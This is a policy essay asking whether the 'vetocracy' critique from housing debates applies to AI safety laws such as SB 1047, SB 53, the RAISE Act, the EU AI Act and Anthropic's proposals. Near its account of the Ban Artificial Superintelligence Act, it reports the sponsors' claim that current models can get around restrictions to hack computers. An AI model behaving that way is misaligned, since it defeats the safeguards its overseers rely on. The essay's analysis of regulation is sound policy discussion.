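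Cowen comes closest in the essay already quoted, which first appeared on his blog in March 2023. He asks what kind of civilisation lacks the confidence to face more intelligence, and wonders whether such societies might perish with or without AI. He is treating a society's response to AI as a sign of its general vigour. In the same essay he supports work on alignment and says he has funded some. The dial theory allows such work as long as it is done quietly.

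Cowen's column that June, *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, is evidence against the dial theory, which holds that warnings about AI slow everything down. The column responded to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, signed by many leading AI executives and engineers, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Cowen expected the statement to speed AI up. He predicted that because it used the word "extinction", national security officials would take over the subject, push ordinary regulators aside and insist on American superiority. His other objections were about tactics. Many of the best-known signatories were on the West Coast, hardly any came from the Midwest or the South, and the group offered no policy recommendations. In *Where the AI extinction warning goes wrong* (2023), on his blog Marginal Revolution, he remarked that his arguments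 did not require any particular view of the risk.

Mowshowitz's best evidence that the dial theory fits Cowen is an older exchange about Covid. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups deliberately infect themselves in isolation. Cowen replied that in practice this would turn into letting the virus spread unchecked, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". When a reader objected that Cowen makes fine distinctions about immigration and state capacity, Mowshowitz answered that the theory allows some nuance, since going too far on those subjects provokes a backlash. That makes it hard to say what Cowen could write that would count against the theory. Another reader thought ordinary motivated reasoning was a more likely explanation.

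More recently, Cowen has acted as if caution about AI need not slow progress elsewhere. The summary of his March 2026 column for The Free Press calls it tempting for government to put brakes on AI and warns that America's enemies won't. But in July he signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement whose backers included sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). It asks for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). The statement is mainly about jobs and growth, and "guardrails" could mean almost anything. Even so, someone who thought public alarm about AI slowed progress everywhere would have had good reason not to sign.

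In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen argues that once a platform restricts even terrible content, agencies and pressure groups demand that it restrict more, and he expects the same for what AI may say. He calls this slippery slope "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", which sounds like the dial theory, but his argument is about restrictions on speech and doesn't extend to housing permits. Fortune (2023) also read him as writing about speech, and pointed out that he gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far.

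The same essay makes another argument, about who benefits from rules. Andreessen compares sincere campaigners for AI safety to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, and AI executives who want regulation to the bootleggers who profited from it. He says the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reforms of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. This is a serious objection to a badly written licensing law. It has little to do with a dial, because a law could entrench large AI companies without affecting anyone's power to build a house.

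The manifesto Andreessen published that October, after Mowshowitz's essay, is much closer to the theory. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle together, as names for one long campaign against technology, and he counts vetocracy among his enemies. He also expects the bad ideas that "effectively outlawed fission" to be used against fusion next, so he thinks hostility to one technology spreads to another. But he denies that AI could ever want to kill anyone. The dial theory explains why someone might give up a justified exception, and Andreessen doesn't think an exception for AI is justified.

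The theory fits history poorly. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that society slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping all other technology. Another observed that most people already want superweapons regulated and don't think of them as "progress". Mowshowitz found the theory incomplete, though he thought a dial of this kind "somewhat exists".

Nuclear power is a more awkward example than the commenter suggested, because Yglesias thinks the ideas of the 1970s campaign against it still matter in fights over where to put wind farms, solar farms and long-distance power lines. In the history of housing, though, the clearest case of spreading involves a law. California wrote its environmental review law in general terms, for projects that need a public agency's approval, which let people later use it against apartments. A law that covers only the most capable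 AI models would not give neighbours a way to delay an apartment building. It could expand to cover more kinds of AI, and opponents have better reason to expect that kind of spreading.

Mowshowitz wanted separate dials for AI capabilities and for everything else. He argued that if people could turn the second far up, they would feel less pressure to keep the first high, because they would no longer depend on AI for most of their hopes of progress. He offered a trade in which people worried about extinction would campaign for housing, energy, transport, immigration and science, and even for everyday uses of AI. In return, defenders of progress would shift their attention to those subjects too, and stop publishing arguments about extinction that they didn't expect to survive scrutiny.

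One of his readers drew the opposite lesson from vetocracy. This reader argued that speeding up progress in other fields takes so much coordination that it is largely hopeless, while a few people with the right discoveries can still advance AI. So the worse vetocracy is elsewhere, the more important it is to leave AI alone. The argument has some merit, but the products of AI would still face the choke points Klein described to Cowen. An AI-designed drug still has to go through trials, and a new energy technology still needs permits.

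Within AI, the useful and the harmful may also be harder to separate than Mowshowitz hoped. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is never possible "to separate the lions from the lambs". The knowledge of viruses that lets a model design a vaccine may also let it design a weapon. This overlap makes it difficult to restrain dangerous AI without losing some useful AI, but it isn't an obstacle to restraining AI while building more apartments.

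### Vetoes that keep AI unregulated

The critique can also count in favour of AI rules, because legislatures have veto points that can block them. Vetoes protect whatever happens by default. In San Francisco, a developer may not build until officials approve, so a veto stops construction. An AI company may normally release a model unless a law prevents it, so a veto in the legislature stops regulation. Tsebelis makes the general point that whether people like policy stability depends on whether they like the status quo.

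Tsebelis counts the House, the Senate and the president as three veto players, and uses them to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while small changes were possible afterwards. An ambitious AI licensing bill would probably fail too, while a modest disclosure bill would have a better chance. State governments have vetoes too, and California's governor used his to block SB 1047 in 2024.

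Removing vetoes can lead to more legislation, as it did in the European Union. Until 1987, any member government could normally block a law because decisions required unanimity. The Single European Act brought in qualified majority voting, and by Tsebelis's account governments then introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. An opponent of AI regulation who wants the same reform in Washington should expect some of the new laws to be about AI.

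Fukuyama's original complaint was that electoral majorities cannot get decisions made. If a majority wants frontier AI tested before release and three or four veto points prevent it, that is vetocracy in his sense. Opponents of the testing may still be right about the policy, but they are relying on the same kind of obstruction that abundance writers condemn in housing. Gridlock is also not a dependable way to prevent regulation. Tsebelis warns that when a political system can't produce change, judges or bureaucrats may make the rules themselves.

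The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Thompson in 2025, shares the abundance writers' dislike of excess procedure and applies it to AI. He concludes in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that lawmakers should write AI rules so that bad ones are easier to remove. One of his tools is the sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature votes to keep it. In Tsebelis's terms, this reverses the default, because the chamber or president who could have blocked the law at the start can now block its renewal. Blocking renewal is useful if the rule has turned out badly but harmful if it was working. Frazier admits that temporary laws often become permanent anyway, and that vague clauses create uncertainty for companies.

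He also proposes sunrise clauses, which keep a law from taking effect until the regulator shows that it can enforce it. He points out that California's privacy agency fell so far behind on its rules that a court delayed their enforcement. The idea is sensible, but it creates another veto point, because legislators who lost the vote on an AI bill could still stop it by refusing to fund the regulator's staff.

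## Do AI safety laws give anyone a veto?

The AI safety laws that California and New York have enacted do not let anyone stop a company from releasing a model. Both legislatures passed earlier bills that would have, by prohibiting the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but California's governor vetoed the bill and New York's governor removed the provision through renegotiation. The European Commission has more power over model releases than either state, and several American proposals from 2026 would go further than that.

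### Two bills that would have let a court stop a release

The California legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in August 2024. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, plus some expensive modified versions of them.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety plan precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer would also have had to publish the plan with sensitive parts removed. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage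 from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

None of this required permission. The developer ran its own tests and judged the results, and its first signed statement of compliance was not due until 30 days after it began using the model. But it could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask a judge to order the developer to stop. If the violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost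 of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations on which models to cover and how audits should work. The board would have had no role in approving individual models.

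The word "unreasonable" was the more serious problem. The bill required courts to consider the quality of the safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' plans, but none of these factors was conclusive. A nervous company might therefore have held back a model that no official had objected to, a drawback that counting veto points doesn't capture.

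Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it held large models to strict standards even for the most basic uses, and worried that it might curtail innovation. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

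Newsom's reasoning has little to do with vetocracy. He did not complain that too many people could block a model, and his main objection, taken at face value, is a reason to regulate more models.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a similar bill that Alex Bores had sponsored in the Assembly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's Attorney General could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

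Under either bill, an Attorney General had to sue and a judge had to agree before a release could be stopped. A neighbourhood group could not have started the process, whereas one did so against the San Francisco tower. The vetocracy critique applies to such a rule because an official could hold up a particular model, but its complaint that too many people can block a project has little force here.

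### What the states enacted instead

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the training-cost test. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part.

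The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the model's release. A company can therefore publish both at the same time, and nobody has to read the report before the public gets the model. This is the main difference from California's environmental review, which has to come before construction.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. It also revives CalCompute, a plan from SB 1047 for a public computing cluster, although that part takes effect only if the state funds it.

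The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Lawmakers had cut the figure from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. For the smallest company in the large-developer category, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

SB 53 comes closest to restraining a release by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises not to release a model that fails a certain test and then releases it anyway, the state can fine it. The company therefore writes its own veto, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a careful company that makes firm commitments runs more legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

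SB 53 even removes some potential veto points. It overrides any rule about developers' management of catastrophic risk that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025, so San Francisco's supervisors can't use such a rule to block a model the way they blocked the tower.

New York ended up with almost the same law as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the final version replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

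The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) omits the ban on unreasonable risk and the power to seek an injunction. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's rule.

One provision resembles a licence but, as written, only requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's financial regulator. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The act does not require the office to approve the statement or give it any grounds to refuse one. A company that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid share. The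 office does decide what form the statement takes and what further information it must contain, so a hostile office could make filing slow.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. This should reassure people who worry that these laws block AI, but less so those who worry that they change too little. Both state laws also leave other legal duties in place, so a court might still stop a release on other grounds.

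### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition. It must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

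The developer does not need approval before release. After release, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's staff may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, hundreds of times what California can impose for one violation.

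The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing them a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

This is a veto, though it normally comes after release. The Act makes the Commission the only enforcer of these duties, so 27 national regulators can't each order a recall. Companies that build products on a model may complain about its developer, but a complaint does not suspend anything. On this point, the Act roughly follows the vetocracy critique's recommendation to put one accountable body in charge and let the activity continue while that body investigates. The Act sets no deadline for completing an investigation, but this matters less when the model is already on sale.

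### Testing with the power to block

Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported the state transparency laws but later decided they were not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks, so Anthropic backed disclosure first, to gather evidence. By June 2026 he thought that evidence existed, above all in the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Developers would be required to have their models tested and audited, and the government would block or reverse the release of models that failed.

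Anthropic (2026) published a framework with the details on the same day. It covers developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for dangers from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. They would publish the results, issue a risk report every six months, and give at least one independent evaluator access to their most capable models.

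Anthropic's framework is lighter than the comparison with aviation suggests. A new type of airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it, but under the framework a company can release a model without a regulator's approval. The regulator could step in only when it found one of four violations: missing reports, an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

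Anthropic presents these powers as options and pairs them with possible limits. One limit would require the agency to go to court for any remedy, with a faster process for imminent dangers. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

If lawmakers adopted both limits, blocking a model for being dangerous would require an adverse finding, an agency that chose to act on it and a judge who agreed. This is nearly the reverse of the San Francisco tower, where several bodies could each say no. Suppose an evaluator, an agency and a judge would each stop one model in five, independently of the others. If any one of them could block a release, they would stop about 49 per cent of models:

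$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

If all three had to agree, they would stop under 1 per cent:

$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

The gap would be smaller if they made the same judgments, but these limits still put more obstacles in the way of blocking a model. Someone who is more afraid of the models than of the regulator may think there are too many obstacles.

The procedural violations are more worrying. People can argue indefinitely about whether an evaluator had "sufficient" time and access, much as they argue about whether an environmental study was thorough enough. A company could lose permission to release its next model over the quality of a review, even if nobody had found anything dangerous.

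Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposals as going far beyond anything then seriously considered in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The thresholds weaken that charge by exempting small companies, but the costs would burden a company just above them more than they would burden Anthropic. The evaluator in OpenAI's federal framework, published eight days earlier, could not block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

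### A waiting period for AI that improves AI

By September, Amodei was arguing that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Amodei's sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation. The most novel was a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, which would require a company that had finished a new frontier model to wait before using it to improve the next one.

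Amodei proposed that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

A fixed waiting period gives no one a veto, because no reviewer can fail the company and the wait ends on a known date. It is still a delay, so the part of the vetocracy critique that treats delay as a harm applies to it. The amount of harm depends on how fast research moves. If a company takes six months to get from one model to the next and can do nothing useful during a 90-day wait, each generation takes nine months. If AI shortens the research to one month, each generation takes four months with the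 same wait. The rule therefore slows research most, in proportion, when AI is speeding it up most, which is presumably the intention. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

Deciding what counts as improving the next model would be harder. Amodei observes in his June essay that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, so a broad definition would cover nearly everything their engineers do. Somebody would have to set the definition and inspect the companies' internal work, and that person could end up with a veto, which the clock alone does not create.

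### A ban that may cover today's models

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in Reason on 19 November, reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill lists six of these, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

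Schlangen's best objection is about the first characteristic on the list, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors stated in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed characteristic. By their account, the bill bans models that companies already sell.

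This objection is hard to answer as a criticism of the drafting. Sanders and Casar could reply that they want a pause and that existing models are part of the problem. But then the bill would recall current AI as well as ban superintelligence, and its title understates what it does. The objection doesn't rule out a ban with a better definition. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress, and thought some Republicans might support it. That bill would need the same kind of definition as Amodei's waiting period.

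A ban passed by Congress would stop more than any reviewer could, but it wouldn't be vetocracy in Fukuyama's sense, because a majority would have decided on it. The reasons to oppose it are that AI is valuable and that the definition is bad. The proposed department might count as vetocracy if it had to decide which systems show a forbidden trait.

### Federal rules and the attempt to override the states

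As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to require a frontier model to pass a test or get an official's approval before release. Amodei was still asking for such legislation at the end of November, and Casar was planning for the next Congress. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental move towards a greater role for government and asked for more, which suggests that the order stopped well short of letting the government block releases.

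The federal government has put more effort into stopping the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Such an order can't overturn a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

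A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June 2026, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the 269-page bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, obtain a form of third-party audit and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. That month, CSIS still described pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, as a government goal, and Congress does not seem to have enacted it since. If Congress did, SB 53 would no longer apply wherever federal law pre-empted it.

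The case for pre-emption is the most convincing use of the vetocracy critique, but it depends on what the states require. If every state passed a law like SB 1047, fifty Attorneys General could go to court over the same model, and a company with one national product might have to satisfy the strictest state. Disclosure laws would create a lot of paperwork but no vetoes, even if all fifty states passed them. Anthropic's framework would let Congress override state laws only on the specific matters Congress had chosen to regulate, and only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's own proposals. The states have not yet created overlapping vetoes, so a weak federal law that displaced state laws would be guarding against a possible future problem.

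### Where each measure falls

The critique has little bearing on existing state laws. It applies most clearly to rules that let someone examine a particular model and refuse it, and so far the Commission is the only body here with that power.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Place on the scale | Who can stop a release | Does the vetocracy critique apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Disclosure and incident reporting | No one | Hardly |
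| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure and incident reporting, with registration | No one | Hardly, unless the office makes filing slow |
| Great American AI Act | Draft published in June 2026 | Disclosure, with an outside audit | No one, unless release depends on the audit | Only if the audit can block a release |
| EU duties for systemic risk | In force | Required testing | The Commission, normally after release | Partly; there is one veto and no wait for approval |
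| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Required testing, with a ban on unreasonable risk | A judge, if the Attorney General sues | Partly; the vague standard matters more than the number of vetoes |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Replaced in 2026 | Required testing, with a ban on unreasonable risk | A judge, if the Attorney General sues | Partly, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | Required testing, close to licensing | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Yes, above all to disputes over the quality of a review |
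| Amodei's speed limit | Proposal; Anthropic waits 14 days voluntarily | A temporary pause on using a model for AI research | No one; the wait ends by itself | Only the objection to delay |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Ban | Congress, in advance | No, except perhaps to the new department |

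## Would AI oversight repeat the failures of administrative procedure?

California's and New York's AI laws require companies to write safety frameworks, risk reports and incident reports, but they give nobody a veto over a model. Abundance writers distrust compulsory paperwork as well as vetoes. One of their main sources is *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), in which the law professor Nicholas Bagley attacks the procedures that American law imposes on government agencies. Klein is among the liberals who have embraced it, according to an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

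Bagley writes about procedures that bind the government, whereas AI laws mostly bind companies. His argument therefore needs some adjustment before it applies to AI, and part of it favours regulators.

### Why liberals trust procedure and Bagley doesn't

Bagley begins with a bill, proposed by Republicans in Congress, that would make agencies hold oral hearings with cross-examination before issuing major rules. Democrats objected that this would stop agencies from protecting the public. Bagley asks why, if more procedure helps people who want less regulation, Democrats don't try to remove some of the existing procedure.

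His answer is that liberal lawyers believe procedure makes agencies legitimate and prevents capture. Agencies seem to need special checks because their unelected officials write rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them. Capture occurs when a small, well-organised group bends an agency's decisions at the public's expense.

The basic procedure, called notice and comment, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency announces a proposed rule, lets the public comment, and publishes the final version with a short statement of its purpose. In the 1960s and 1970s, judges made this procedure much more burdensome by expecting agencies to disclose all their evidence, answer every important comment in public, and start again if the final rule departed too far from the proposal. They also developed hard-look review, in which a court can strike down a rule if it finds that the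 agency failed to consider the relevant factors or reasoned poorly.

An agency can't predict which comments a judge will find important, so it answers nearly all of them at length. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. Significant federal rules also need approval from a White House office, where about four dozen staff have had to review between 415 and 831 actions a year, or roughly 9 to 17 per person.

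Legal scholars call the result ossification, meaning that rulemaking becomes so slow and risky that agencies avoid it or settle for weaker rules. The evidence is mixed. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies issued many of them, and fairly quickly. Bagley replies that the theory is about economically important rules, that a count doesn't measure how strong the rules are, and that the number should have grown anyway as the world became more complex. The first two replies are good, but the third makes ossification hard to disprove, because nobody can observe how many rules agencies would have written without the procedures.

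On legitimacy, Bagley argues that if agencies did violate the Constitution, a comment period would not fix the violation. He also doubts that the public cares about procedure. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without notice and comment, and courts hardly review its decisions, yet 63 per cent of Americans viewed it favourably in a 2018 poll. This shows that an agency can win public trust without much procedure, though the Fed may be too unusual for the same to hold for other agencies.

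A rule about wetlands is a better example, because the agencies did nearly everything that supporters of procedure could want. To define which wetlands federal law protects, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers reviewed 1,200 scientific studies and received over a million comments. Most commenters on one central definition found it too vague, and the main request was for clear distance limits, which the agencies adopted. Several states then sued, arguing partly that the final rule differed too much from the proposal, although many of them had asked for that change. By 2019, after a change of president and several conflicting court orders, roughly half the states were under the new rule and half under the old ones.

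The belief that procedure prevents capture has less support, because procedures open to everyone mostly help those who can afford to use them. In a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, industry sent 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups sent 4 per cent. Industry also had 170 times as many meetings, calls and letters with the agency before the proposals were published. Bagley counted 106 reported cases about agency rules in Washington's federal courts in 2015 and 2016. Regulated companies or their trade associations brought 66 of them, and public interest groups took part in 30.

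Bagley concludes that procedure favours people who want the government to do nothing. An agency has to defend the rules it issues in court, but seldom has to defend leaving a problem alone. Delay also gives opponents time to lobby or wait for an election. Bagley doesn't want to abolish procedure, but he thinks lawyers should start out sceptical of each requirement and ask what it achieves and what its drawbacks are.

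### Environmental review as a test case

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, is the federal counterpart of the California law that held up the San Francisco tower. It requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of major projects they build, fund or approve, and to consider alternatives, but it doesn't forbid harmful projects. For the largest projects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement. It decides what to study, develops alternatives, publishes a draft, answers the public's comments in writing, and publishes a final version. *The Hostile Turn in Administrative Procedure, and the Ad Hoc Exceptions* says many later procedural laws copied this design.

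Final environmental impact statements averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020). Appendices averaged another 1,042 pages. The council, a White House office that oversees the act, had told agencies that the main text should normally be fewer than 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Of the statements finished in 2018, about 19 per cent were within the lower limit and 51 per cent within the higher one, even without counting supporting material such as summaries and lists of preparers.

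The median time to complete an environmental impact statement, from the official notice to the final version, fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Of the 1,903 statements since 2010, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. But only about 1 per cent of federal environmental reviews require a full statement. The Department of Transportation's environmental assessments, which are shorter than full statements, took 9.6 months on average.

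Critics blame the courts for much of the length and delay of these statements. Judges applied hard-look review to them, so agencies risked losing a lawsuit if they left something out but risked nothing by adding 300 unnecessary pages. This would explain why so many agencies ignored the page limits. The council's figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. The council lists possible lawsuits among the factors that may make statements longer, but doesn't measure their effect. Its timings end with the final statement, so they exclude any later lawsuit.

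Environmental reviews and litigation can badly delay individual projects. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction*, by lawyers who have represented mining interests, cites an Alaskan gold mine that they delayed by 17 years. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends regulation, answers that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. Both could be right, since a few extreme cases can frighten agencies and investors even if most delays have other causes.

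In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court considered the federal environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah. A lower court had faulted the review for neglecting the effects of separate projects upstream and downstream of the line. The justices disagreed 8–0 and held that courts owe agencies substantial deference under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), as ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* explains. Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2025) called the act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The Court also said that a judge who finds a flawed review need not always cancel the project's approval while the agency fixes it, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

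This last point may matter most because it distinguishes correcting a document from stopping a project. But the law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree about how much has changed, since the justices disagreed too.

In 2023, Congress also gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement, though they can extend the deadline. Since July 2025, a project's sponsor has been able to pay 125 per cent of the review's cost to get a statement within one year. The Trump administration withdrew the council's binding regulations the same year. The median had already fallen before the 2025 changes, and by 2024 the two-year deadline was too recent to explain much of the improvement.

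### AI assessments and audits as procedure

People who write AI rules have deliberately borrowed from environmental law. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, finds regulators converging on the impact assessment, in which a developer studies the harm its system might do and takes steps to reduce it. The comparison is natural because pollution and AI can both harm many people at once in ways that are hard to trace to a cause. Kaminski warns that regulators who take this approach assume society will use the technology and leave only the details to adjust.

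AI oversight can require a similar document without copying the rest of the environmental review system. Under the environmental act, an agency studies a project, and outsiders can sue if they think the study isn't thorough enough. California's AI law has a company write about its own model, and only the Attorney General can sue. The threat of lawsuits pushes agencies to write too much, while California's law gives companies a reason to promise little.

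The most likely failure of today's AI filings is that they lack substance. This is the main complaint of *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), in which Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that industry has turned audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking, which gives the public a false impression that lawmakers have done enough. They would rather have lawmakers impose duties of loyalty and care on companies and ban the most dangerous systems outright. Their evidence about box-checking comes from data protection and consumer law, where companies have had decades to learn how to game the rules. It is a reason to expect the same of AI safety filings, but it doesn't measure the quality of those filings.

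Selbst gives a structural reason for the same worry in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Only the developer has the information and expertise to assess its system, so any law requiring impact assessments depends on the developer's cooperation. An environmental agency can send its own biologist to look at a wetland, but a regulator that wants to know what a company's unreleased model can do has to get access from the company.

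Outside audits can't solve this unless auditors have a standard to apply. According to a report on AI in regulatory enforcement for ACUS (2024), the federal body that studies administrative procedure, words such as "safe" and "explainable" have no proper working definition. The report also found risk assessment better suited to predictable, measurable harms than to unknown ones. Without a standard, an auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised, but can't say whether a model that passed them is safe enough, so a company with a weak plan could pass every audit.

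### Four tests for a procedure

The environmental act suggests four questions to ask about any AI filing.

An impact statement at least leads to a decision about a project. A risk report under California's law need not lead to anything, because no official has to reach a conclusion about it. A modest improvement would be to require an official to state publicly, after the model's release, whether the company's evidence supports its claims. The official would be judging only the report, so the model could stay on sale in the meantime.

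California's law sets deadlines for companies but no deadline for an official to respond to an alarming report. If an AI review took 26 months, the median for an environmental impact statement in 2024, four of the six-monthly risk reports that Anthropic has proposed would come due before the review ended.

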